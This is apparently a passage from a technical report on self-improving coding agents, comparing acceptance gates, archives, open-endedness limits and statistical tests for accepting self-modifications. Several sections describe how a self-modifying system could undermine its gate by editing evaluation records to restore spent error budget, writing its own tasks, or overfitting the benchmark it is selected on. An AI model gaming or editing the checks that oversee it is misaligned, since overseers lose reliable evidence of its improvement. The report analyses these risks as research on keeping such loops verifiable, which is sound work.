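
| System | Agent that makes the change | Version it changes | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
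|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None | None | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | The chosen parent | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed modifying agent | The original agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer only | The highest scorer | The highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Comparing the full system with a version whose modifying agent is fixed comes close to a direct test of recursion. The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points with the full system and 19 with the fixed modifier, so most of the gain did not require the agent to get better at improving itself. The other 11 points are evidence that it did get better. The share of working candidates was also higher with the full system, at 51.3% compared with 32.5%, which supports this reading.

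Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point difference on that benchmark is unlikely to be chance. They do not report repeats for the reduced versions. The systems also had unequal budgets, since the full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as either the fixed-modifier run or the run without an archive, which each cost about $10,000.

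Removing the archive hurt performance the most. The admission rule stayed the same, but each new working agent replaced the previous one, so a poor change became the starting point for all later changes. This version made no progress on Polyglot. A lenient gate therefore worked only when the system could go back to earlier versions.

### Keeping only the best, or keeping whatever works

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any new agent that still works, even if it scores below its parent. The line of descent that led to its best SWE-bench agent included two of these lower-scoring agents, at iterations 4 and 56. A gate that required a higher score every time would have ended that line at iteration 4.

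The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, uses the stricter rule. In the system that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe, the best version so far always makes the next change, and makes it to itself. Weaker versions stay on record, where the agent can study what failed, but they do not become parents. "Best" means the highest utility:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

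The score runs from 0 to 1, and the utility of any problem that reaches the five-minute limit is halved. Under these weights, saving $1 or 30 seconds per problem raises the score as much as gaining 5 percentage points on the benchmark. A version can therefore score higher by being cheaper or faster, even if it solves slightly fewer problems.

SICA ran for 15 iterations at a cost of about $7,000. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, with many setbacks. Iteration 4 scored 38%, the next four scored between 27% and 37%, and iteration 9 reached 47%. Iteration 13 fell back to 27% before iteration 14 reached the peak. Because the system could return to its best version, a bad candidate wasted only one round of work and testing. Part of the gain came from faster file editing, which let later versions finish more tasks within the five-minute limit that had held down the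 original agent's score.

The agent improved much less where the underlying model was already strong. On difficult mathematics and science questions, it mostly handed the problem to a reasoning model, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps the agent added hindered that model.

A strict rule has clear advantages. The version in use never gets worse on the measured score, apart from errors in measurement, and the designers can stop at any time and keep the best version so far. Of the Gödel Agent trials, 14% ended below their starting point, and a strict rule would have prevented most of those declines. The rule also concentrates testing on descendants of the strongest version.

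The main drawback of a strict gate is that it misses changes that help only in combination. Suppose the invented agent gets a new search tool and at first solves 91 tasks because it uses the tool at the wrong moments, but a later instruction on when to use it would raise the total to 105. A strict gate rejects the tool before the instruction is written, so the system finds the pair only if it proposes both at once. An archive lets the system add the tool first and the instruction later. It also lets the system try several implementations of one idea, which mattered in the Darwin Gödel Machine because different versions of the same editing tool scored very differently.

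An archive makes both kinds of gate error less serious, because accepting a poor candidate does not displace a better one, and a good candidate with an unlucky score can still become a parent later. However, it requires more testing of weak agents. Someone also still has to make a strict choice of one version to use, and Zhang and colleagues chose the one with the highest score. The argument for an archive does not carry over easily to safety gates, because an unsafe version has to run before it can lead to a better one.

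The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0% on SWE-bench with its archive and 39.7% when it always branched from the highest scorer, a setup Zhang and colleagues intended as a replica of SICA's approach. This is one comparison in one setting, and an archive won't always be worthwhile. But Robeyns and colleagues report a related weakness in SICA. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with poor suggestions tended to keep producing variations on them.

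Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s predates both systems and takes a middle course between them. As the survey by Ren and colleagues describes it, the algorithm makes changes first and later undoes those that long-term reward does not justify. It can tolerate a temporary drop in performance without keeping every version as a possible parent.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each proposed change comes from one agent's failure on one task, even though the archive holds records of many agents attempting many tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, published in August 2026, uses those records to decide what to change. Liu and colleagues built it on the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, and gave it three ways to prepare an edit:

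- *Clonal mutation* uses the record of one agent failing one task, as earlier systems did.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* compares the same agent's records on different tasks and looks for a recurring fault.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* compares two agents from different branches on the same task. If one succeeded, the other tries to adapt the useful behaviour to its own code, without copying the source files.

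The system picks at random among the methods for which it has enough records. It also gives agents more of the tasks that another agent has failed, so it can compare branches more often.

A simple model explains why comparison should help. Suppose a harness has L parts, d of them faulty, and a task needs k parts to be right. If each part is drawn independently, the chance of solving the task is

P = ((L − d) / L)^k

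With 100 parts, 20 of them faulty, and three parts per task, the chance P that a task uses no faulty part is about 51%. Repairing 10 of the faulty parts raises it to 73%. A single failure shows only that at least one of the task's parts is faulty. If an agent fails two tasks for the same reason, the fault must be in a part that both tasks use, which usually leaves far fewer parts to check. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing such failures gives an edit a better chance of repairing a real fault. The proof assumes that the comparison is sound. An agent that wrongly attributes two unrelated failures to the same cause would look for the fault in the wrong parts.

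They tested the design with a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 self-modifications. The last two rows show agents evolved on Polyglot and then tested, without further changes, on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger codebases, and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
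|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot agent on multilingual SWE-bench | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Polyglot result is the strongest. The five-point lead on SWE-bench is three tasks out of 60. The harness evolved on Polyglot also worked with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more powerful model, which solved 96.9% of the full benchmark.

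Removing the comparisons across tasks lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing those across branches lowered it to 74.6%. The variant without branch comparisons could still compare tasks, yet it scored below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%. Either one kind of comparison helps little without the other, or chance accounts for several points in these runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent runs they could make.

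The design strengthens the case for keeping weaker versions. An agent with a low overall score may have solved a task that the leader failed, and the record of how it did so is useful even if no later version branches from that agent. SICA's rule could accommodate this because it also keeps failures on record, whereas a loop that deletes rejected candidates could not.

### Gates with less testing

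Running candidates on tasks takes most of the time and money in these searches, so later systems are designed to do less of it. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a language model reads the code of two agents and judges which is better. The system, SIFT, combines many such judgments into a ranking and tests the most promising agents first. Judging one candidate against 10 others costs about $0.44, compared with $6 to run it on 50 Polyglot tasks.

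SIFT started from the same initial agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine and reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark within 30 steps, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after 80. The SIFT run took under five hours and cost $150. That run and three repeats all scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The comparison slightly favors SIFT, because the model that wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's modifications had been discontinued and Fu and colleagues used a replacement that was slightly better at Polyglot tasks.

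*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces ELITE, which removes task scores from the loop. The current agent produces seven modified copies of itself, each with a different improvement. A language model reads the code of the copies that work, selects compatible changes, and combines them into one new version. The gate then checks that this version compiles, starts and uses its tools correctly. If it passes, it replaces the current agent, whether or not it is better at programming.

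The methods compared below started from the same agent and used the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine used SWE-bench Pro tasks in its search, while ELITE received no benchmark results. The last row shows ELITE without its checks.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
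| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains disappeared on the two benchmarks it had not used for its search. ELITE did better on those two and nearly matched it on the one it had used. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' 2025 finding that their SWE-bench agent's gains transferred. The newer experiment started from a much stronger agent, which may have had fewer general faults to fix and more to gain from habits that suit one benchmark. Whatever the reason, a rising score on the tasks used as the gate is weak evidence of general improvement.

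The checks were essential, because without them ELITE ended below its starting point on all three benchmarks. Even with them, it had setbacks. In one closely studied run, two of the five accepted updates lowered performance, as one would expect when the checks do not measure performance.

A simpler variant produced one modified copy at a time and kept it if it worked. It improved from 60.0% to 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro, with no gain on the other benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive used a similar rule and improved only from 20% to 23% on SWE-bench. The models, tasks and checks all differ between the two systems, and the variant ran only once. Still, a likely explanation for the larger gain is that newer models propose fewer harmful changes, so the system has less need of an archive to recover from them.

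Another variant kept the seven copies but tested each on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and selected the highest scorer. It reached 91.7% on that benchmark, six points above ELITE, but scored lower on the other two. This variant also ran only once, but the result fits the broader comparison, in which selecting by score helped most on the benchmark used for selection.

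## Whether gated self-improvement is open-ended

A benchmark score cannot rise past 100%, so even a perfect record on a fixed benchmark would not show that a system could keep improving. The ability to keep improving is usually called open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces stays both novel and learnable.

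### Novel and learnable

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, strategies for a game or versions of a coding agent. The observer studies the first t artifacts, tries to predict a later one, number T, and is wrong by some amount ℓ(t, T). Writing E for the average, the two conditions are:

- *Novelty.* For any t and any T after it, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops studying will eventually meet something harder to predict.
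- *Learnability.* For any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the history makes later artifacts easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because a viewer soon learns that it is static and has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended to an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse, and already familiar to an alien who knows far more about flight.

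Suppose someone tries to predict which of the 200 programming tasks each new version of the invented coding agent will solve. Once a version solves all 200, the prediction is trivial and the novelty is gone. The agent would then remain open-ended only if later versions could do new things that the tasks do not measure. It could also be open-ended while its score stayed flat, if it kept finding useful abilities outside the benchmark.

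"Open-ended" can also describe a method of search. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper calls the system's search open-ended because it branches from an archive of earlier versions. In this sense, the term describes how the search chooses which earlier version to modify next, not how long the improvements will continue.

Four things could plausibly limit how far a gated loop can improve: the frozen model, the fixed benchmark, the fixed improvement procedure, and the supply of computing power and outside information.

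### The frozen model

The self-modifying coding agents in the previous section all kept their language models frozen. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this limits them. On programming problems that the search had not used, the evolved harness raised GPT-5 mini's score from 34.8% to 40.1%. Putting the larger GPT-5 into the same harness raised the score to 48.8%. Self-improvement therefore added 5.3 points, and changing the model added another 8.7.

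Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended to an observer who can learn the dataset's patterns, because that observer eventually has nothing left to learn. They allow that the model may look open-ended to people, whose memories are too small to absorb all the data.

The best reply is that a system with frozen weights can still change, because its harness can save what the agent discovers and put it back into the model's context, the text the model works from. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model might recombine ideas endlessly in this way if something outside it checks the results, as a gate does. The harness is also ordinary code, so enough edits could turn it into any program. But the frozen model has to write those edits, so in practice the system cannot reach programs that the model would never propose, even if it could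 write them in principle.

Designers can also let the loop change the weights. ASI-Evolve, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does something close to this. It creates variations of AI models, alters how they are trained and adjusts their data, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*. Changing the weights removes the limit set by a frozen model only if the models the loop produces go on to run it. Such a loop is also likely to be slower, since each candidate needs training before the gate can test it. Wang and colleagues consider weight changes compatible with their method but have not yet extended it to include them.

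### The fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark cannot measure improvement beyond a perfect score. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2% on its Polyglot tasks, so a successor could gain at most 6.8 points.

Making the set of tasks very large delays the problem but doesn't remove it. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world, has 25 billion possible tasks, and its training program picks the ones the agent can learn most from. It still stopped showing much new behaviour after about a month of training. A larger network and a wider range of tasks each let the agent handle more environments, so both the agent and the tasks contributed to the plateau. Hughes and colleagues would call AdA *finitely* open-ended, with a horizon of about a month. That label seems more useful than a plain yes or no, because nobody can observe a system forever.

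The tests can get harder as the system improves. AlphaGo, the Go program, played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did and there was no top score to reach. People who studied its games got better at playing against it, but it kept finding strategies that beat them. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended, though only within Go. For broader systems, they suggest generating new tasks and adjusting the difficulty so that the tasks stay hard but learnable.

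Scores on new tasks can't be compared with scores on old ones, so the gate has to run both the incumbent and the candidate on the new set. Someone must also decide which new tasks are worth solving. If the system writes them, it may drift toward tasks that suit it, and the gate is no longer a protected verifier because the system controls its test data.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is partly open-ended. Fu and colleagues describe a system that evolves a reviewer agent together with the coding agent, and the reviewer gives extra feedback before the full Polyglot evaluation. This feedback can keep changing as the reviewer evolves, but Polyglot still has a maximum score.

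### Why the current score is a poor guide

Selecting agents by score can misdirect a search long before scores reach 100%. Most gates so far rest on the assumption that a high-scoring agent is the best starting point for further changes. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing, in finished searches, each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants later reached. The scores that guided SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine only weakly predicted the descendants' best scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 on two benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

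Their Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure they would like to have, clade-metaproductivity or CMP, is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over every a′ in the clade of a ]

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

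estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose a search has three branches. Each begins with one agent that has produced two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Branch | First agent | Its children | Whole clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 and 8 | 29 of 60 | 48% |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 and 11 | 31 of 60 | 52% |
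| C | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 and 14 | 34 of 60 | 57% |

A gate on current score would keep only branch A's first agent, then reject both of its children for scoring lower. Branch C would never produce its 70% agent, because the gate would have discarded that agent's parent. Selection by clade estimate would favour C's first agent as the next parent, even though it has the lowest score of the three first agents.

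Pooling can hide one excellent agent among many poor relatives, because CMP depends on the best descendant while the estimate is an average. The system compensates by testing strong agents more often. If C's best child attempts 40 more tasks and passes 28, the estimate for the branch rises to 62 of 100. The system also chooses partly at random, with odds that reflect how uncertain each estimate is, so a branch with few results can still be chosen. It creates new agents slowly, adding one only when the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With this rule, 800 tests support about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests each.

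The clade estimates correlated better with later success, at 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the part of each clade that contained the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above the 0.44 for SICA's scores, while the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.87.

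They then ran all three methods from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each:

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot | Processor hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | None |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, and SICA's run there failed with repeated errors before it had used half its budget. The reduction in processor time is much larger, though some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from choosing better parents. A longer search with 8,000 tests on the full 500-task benchmark raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

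Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, without searching for proofs. The theorem covers a simplified setting in which only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of a fixed budget and each self-modification uses one unit of it. It does not establish how close the estimate of CMP comes to the true value.

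A new candidate has no descendants, so its estimated CMP is just its own score. A gate therefore cannot use this clade measure to decide whether to accept a candidate when it first arrives. The measure helps only a system that keeps candidates in an archive and re-evaluates them later, which is another reason to use archives in performance gates.

### The fixed improvement procedure

Choosing better parents does not change how the parents improve themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot edit the routine that turns a failed task into an instruction for the next change. They can still get better at changing themselves, but only because their work is coding, which is also how they change themselves. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code.

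*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by combining two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts out very simple. It receives the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds remaining, and it is allowed to change any of the code.

In five runs, the system worked on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing the reward rules that train a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 on paper review and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot task. When the original meta agent made every change, the paper-review score stayed at 0 and the robot score reached only 0.21. The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so the gain there overstates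 how much its predictions improved.

The next experiment is close to the direct test of recursion described at the start of this report, in which an old and a new improver work on the same system. The researchers took agents from those runs and had them build a grader for mathematical olympiad solutions, a job the agents had never seen. They kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best grader's score improved:

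| Part carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improvement procedure. Among other things, the meta agents had written themselves a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for recording what had worked and why. In one memory entry, an agent noted that its last change had made it accept far too many papers, and it planned a correction.

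This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving, and that the skill can carry over to a new kind of work. It is weaker evidence that improvement can continue indefinitely. When the full system ran for 200 rounds on the grading task, it scored 0.64 starting from the transferred agents and 0.61 starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have sped up the agents' early progress without raising their final score. Starting from a strong human-designed grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

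*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the improved improver must improve itself. It would revise itself twice, once with everything it has learned and once without that knowledge. The first revision should perform better than both the second revision and the improver that produced it. The grading experiment does not show whether an improver can pass this test, because the meta agent stayed fixed and produced graders.

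Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments they fixed the model, the tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents, though they report early trials of letting the system edit that rule. They kept the rest fixed partly for stability and safety. That seems right for a gated system, which can edit its improvement procedure and still have a protected verifier as long as it can't edit the evaluation.

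### Computing power and outside information

Some limits would remain even if the system could rewrite every part of itself. Lu's theory of self-improving agents covers what a system cannot gain from self-modification alone.

Let A stand for everything the system can consult, such as a database or a person who answers questions. Let C(A) be the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can answer correctly for every input. Lu proves that a system that starts with A can solve only problems in C(A), however often it rewrites its solver, its evaluator or its improver. This is because one unchanging program with access to A could simulate the entire process, including the rewrites. For example, the system can never produce a method that determines, for every program with access to A, whether that program eventually stops.

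The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The system has a finite description, and a computer with access to A could carry out every revision.
- It always stops and gives the exact right answer, so being right 99% of the time does not count.
- A includes every outside source. New observations and truly random numbers are additions to A.
- Time and memory are unlimited.

These assumptions make the result much narrower than the claim that a system cannot learn anything new by itself. C(A) already contains every problem that an ordinary computer could ever solve, and Lu states that the theorem does not limit practical improvement. Models also learn from fixed training datasets, even though a fixed dataset of any size does not enlarge C(A), since a programmer could write it into the program.

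One of Lu's examples shows that endless improvement is not always open-ended. An agent with a slow method for some problem stores one more answer at each stage, so it can answer ever more questions quickly. The agent never leaves C(A), and it is not open-ended to an observer who can solve the same problem, because that observer can predict every later version exactly.

In practice, a system can't get all the information it needs by reasoning alone. To learn how a customer's undocumented software behaves, for example, a coding agent has to run it or ask. Hughes and colleagues similarly say that an open-ended system must test its ideas against a source of evidence. Most useful systems do have such a source, and each test at the gate adds a little information. But the supply of quick, inexpensive tests is limited, more so in medicine and robotics than in programming.

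Computing power is the limit that a loop may be able to ease by itself. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to propose algorithms, scores them automatically and builds on the better ones. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) that the company applied it to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. One result was a faster kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, for training Gemini, so the next Gemini needs less computing time to train.

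Kernels suit a gate well because a computer can check that a new version gives the right outputs and takes less time. But the gain from each kernel is limited. If a kernel takes up 10% of training time, making it infinitely fast would shorten training by only 10%. The loop then has to find savings elsewhere, and people still choose where it looks and how to train the next model. AlphaEvolve shows that the feedback exists, but not that it sustains itself.

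### Five levels of self-improvement

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. One motive, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, is the rising cost of developing advanced models. The roadmap ranks systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarizes the levels:

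| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after deployment |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. They put about 370 (75.4%) at Levels 1 and 2, about 92 at Levels 3 and 4, and about 29 (5.9%) at Level 5. Another Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), places most current systems at Levels 2 and 3. The two assessments are similar, and the paper count is the stronger evidence, though it covers only published research.

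By these definitions, the Darwin Gödel Machine fits best at Level 2, even though a separate model does the diagnosis. Hyperagents could reasonably be placed at Level 5 because they rewrite their own improvement procedure, but people still set the tasks and the evaluation. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) claims the first three levels for a system that builds reusable robot skills, and disclaims the fifth. Other schemes number the levels differently. In *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), recursive self-improvement is Level 3, the top of a shorter scale.

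Reaching a high level on the roadmap does not show that a system can keep improving indefinitely. A system could redesign its improvement process once, gain a few points and stop, and it would still belong at Level 5. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem. A Level 5 system can also remain gated, since the roadmap allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto releases.

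## Statistical gates: telling real improvements from lucky scores

A gate that compares scores can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 60 tasks. Its score is 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. This is the typical distance between a score on 60 tasks and the agent's average over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If two such agents attempt separate sets of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 9 points. Giving both agents the same tasks helps, because neither can draw an easier set. If their results then differ on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error is about 6 points. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks was 3.3 points, which chance could easily produce.

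Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, so adding tasks reduces the noise slowly. Picking the highest scorer from several candidates makes the problem worse. If ten candidates would each solve half of all tasks in the long run, the highest score among them on a 60-task test will average about 60%.

### Reusing one test

The simplest gate, often called greedy, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. If both have a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the candidate will score higher about 46% of the time. Over 30 such generations, the gate would accept about 14 changes, none of them a real improvement. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps the ones that look significant.

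Reusing the test adds a bias separate from lucky runs. Proposers usually study the incumbent's failures, so their changes can be suited to those particular tasks. The candidate really is better at the tasks in the test, so the bias shows up only when it is run on other tasks. This bias may explain why, in the comparison with ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 27 points on the benchmark it searched with and nothing on two others.

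The usual remedies for lucky scores are poorly suited to a self-improving system. A larger test set makes scores less noisy, but the number of comparisons keeps growing during the run, and each one is another chance for a lucky score. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons often require knowing the number of comparisons in advance. Fresh tasks for every generation would remove the bias that comes from reusing a test set, but someone has to supply them.

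ZayxShawn measured the damage with small Qwen2.5 language models that revised their own prompts. The gate reused the same 40 problems to judge changes, and ZayxShawn checked on 120 separate problems whether each accepted change had helped. With no large improvement available, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on grade-school mathematics, and 72% to 100% of them were no better than what they replaced. The smallest model finished 4.9 points below where it started. The two larger models lost less or nothing, so pointless changes were a more consistent problem than lower scores.

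### The Statistical Gödel Machine

One response is to keep the structure of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and replace its proof with a statistical test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe such a gate. Its designers first fix a scoring rule and a source of test tasks. U(s) is the average score, between 0 and 1, that version s would get on those tasks. At attempt k, the candidate c competes with the incumbent s, and its true gain is

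μₖ = U(cₖ) − U(sₖ)

The null hypothesis is that μₖ ≤ 0. Accepting a candidate when this is true counts as a false acceptance, even if the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent.

The gate also has an error budget, δ, which limits the chance of making even one false acceptance over the whole run. Before each test, it sets aside part of the budget as that test's level, αₖ, the highest chance of a false acceptance the test may have. One possible schedule is

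αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 0.05, the first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels add up to exactly δ over infinitely many attempts.

The proof uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(any false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The attempts need not be independent, which matters because each candidate descends from whatever the gate accepted earlier. However, each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. If so, and if the scoring rule and tasks stay fixed, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement and that the incumbent never gets worse. This is weaker than Schmidhuber's guarantee, because the test only compares the candidate's score with the incumbent's and does not account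 for what further searching might find.

Wu and colleagues set out the procedure in five steps:

1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development tasks.
2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It sets aside αₖ before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on newly sampled tasks, and accepts the candidate only if the evidence meets that level.
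5. It records the attempt, whatever the outcome, and the next proposal starts from the version now in use.

A rejected candidate still uses up its share of the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The gate therefore has to be a protected verifier, because a system that could edit the records could restore budget it had already used.

Newly sampled tasks can include tasks that have come up before. The gate may draw at random from a fixed pool, provided that it freezes the candidate before drawing. The guarantee then covers only the average score on that pool, so a system that gradually learns the pool could keep passing valid tests without improving at anything else.

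### How much evidence a generation needs

The practical question is how many tests a good candidate needs in order to pass. Wu and colleagues give a number that is enough for a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded scores is likely to stray:

n > (2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Here n is the number of paired tests, each of which runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same task. β is the chance of missing a real gain of μ. Suppose the true gain is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and the designers want a true positive rate of 90%, so β = 0.1. At the first attempt, αₖ = 0.025, and the formula gives 800 × (1.92 + 1.52)², or about 9,500. With the schedule above, later attempts need more:

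| Attempt | Level | Paired tests for a 5-point gain | Paired tests for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 9,500 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 14,700 | 3,700 |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 18,000 | 4,500 |

Forty attempts at 5-point gains would take about 630,000 paired tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, evaluating one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing only the candidate in the first attempt would cost about $55,000.

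The formula assumes the results vary as much as possible, and better statistical methods need fewer tests. If the two versions disagree on only a fifth of the tasks, a standard approximation gives about 830 paired tests at the first attempt and 2,200 at the fortieth. In both calculations, the size of the gain matters more than the attempt number, because halving the gain quadruples the number of tests. A system whose improvements shrink over time therefore needs more and more tests to confirm each one.

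Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a small numerical problem for which they knew every true score. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into between 8 and 64 intervals, and its score was the share of estimates that were accurate enough. Each run started with 16 intervals and considered 40 changes. An initial screen used eight paired tests, and candidates that passed faced up to 1,024 more. The results below are averages over 2,000 runs:

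| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Level of 0.05 for every test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The full gate used nine times as many tests as screening and raised the final score by less than two points. It did no better than the simpler gate that used a level of 0.05 every time. When the researchers required more accurate estimates, screening made no errors, and every gate except the one that rejects everything reached the same score.

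In a noisier simulation, a shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance to 0.2%, from about 4% when every test used a level of 0.05. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. But the budget also led the gate to reject more good candidates. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the gate with the budget accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the gate without it. With at most 512 tests per attempt, a candidate with that gain had a 24% chance of passing at attempt 1 and a 1% chance at attempt 40. Even with the best possible test, its chance at attempt 40 would have been only 4%.

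The researchers also ran the gate twice on a real image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws that the incumbent got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the incumbent got right. The gate accepted it, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher on development images, but it beat the incumbent on 401 test draws and lost on 405, so the gate rejected it.

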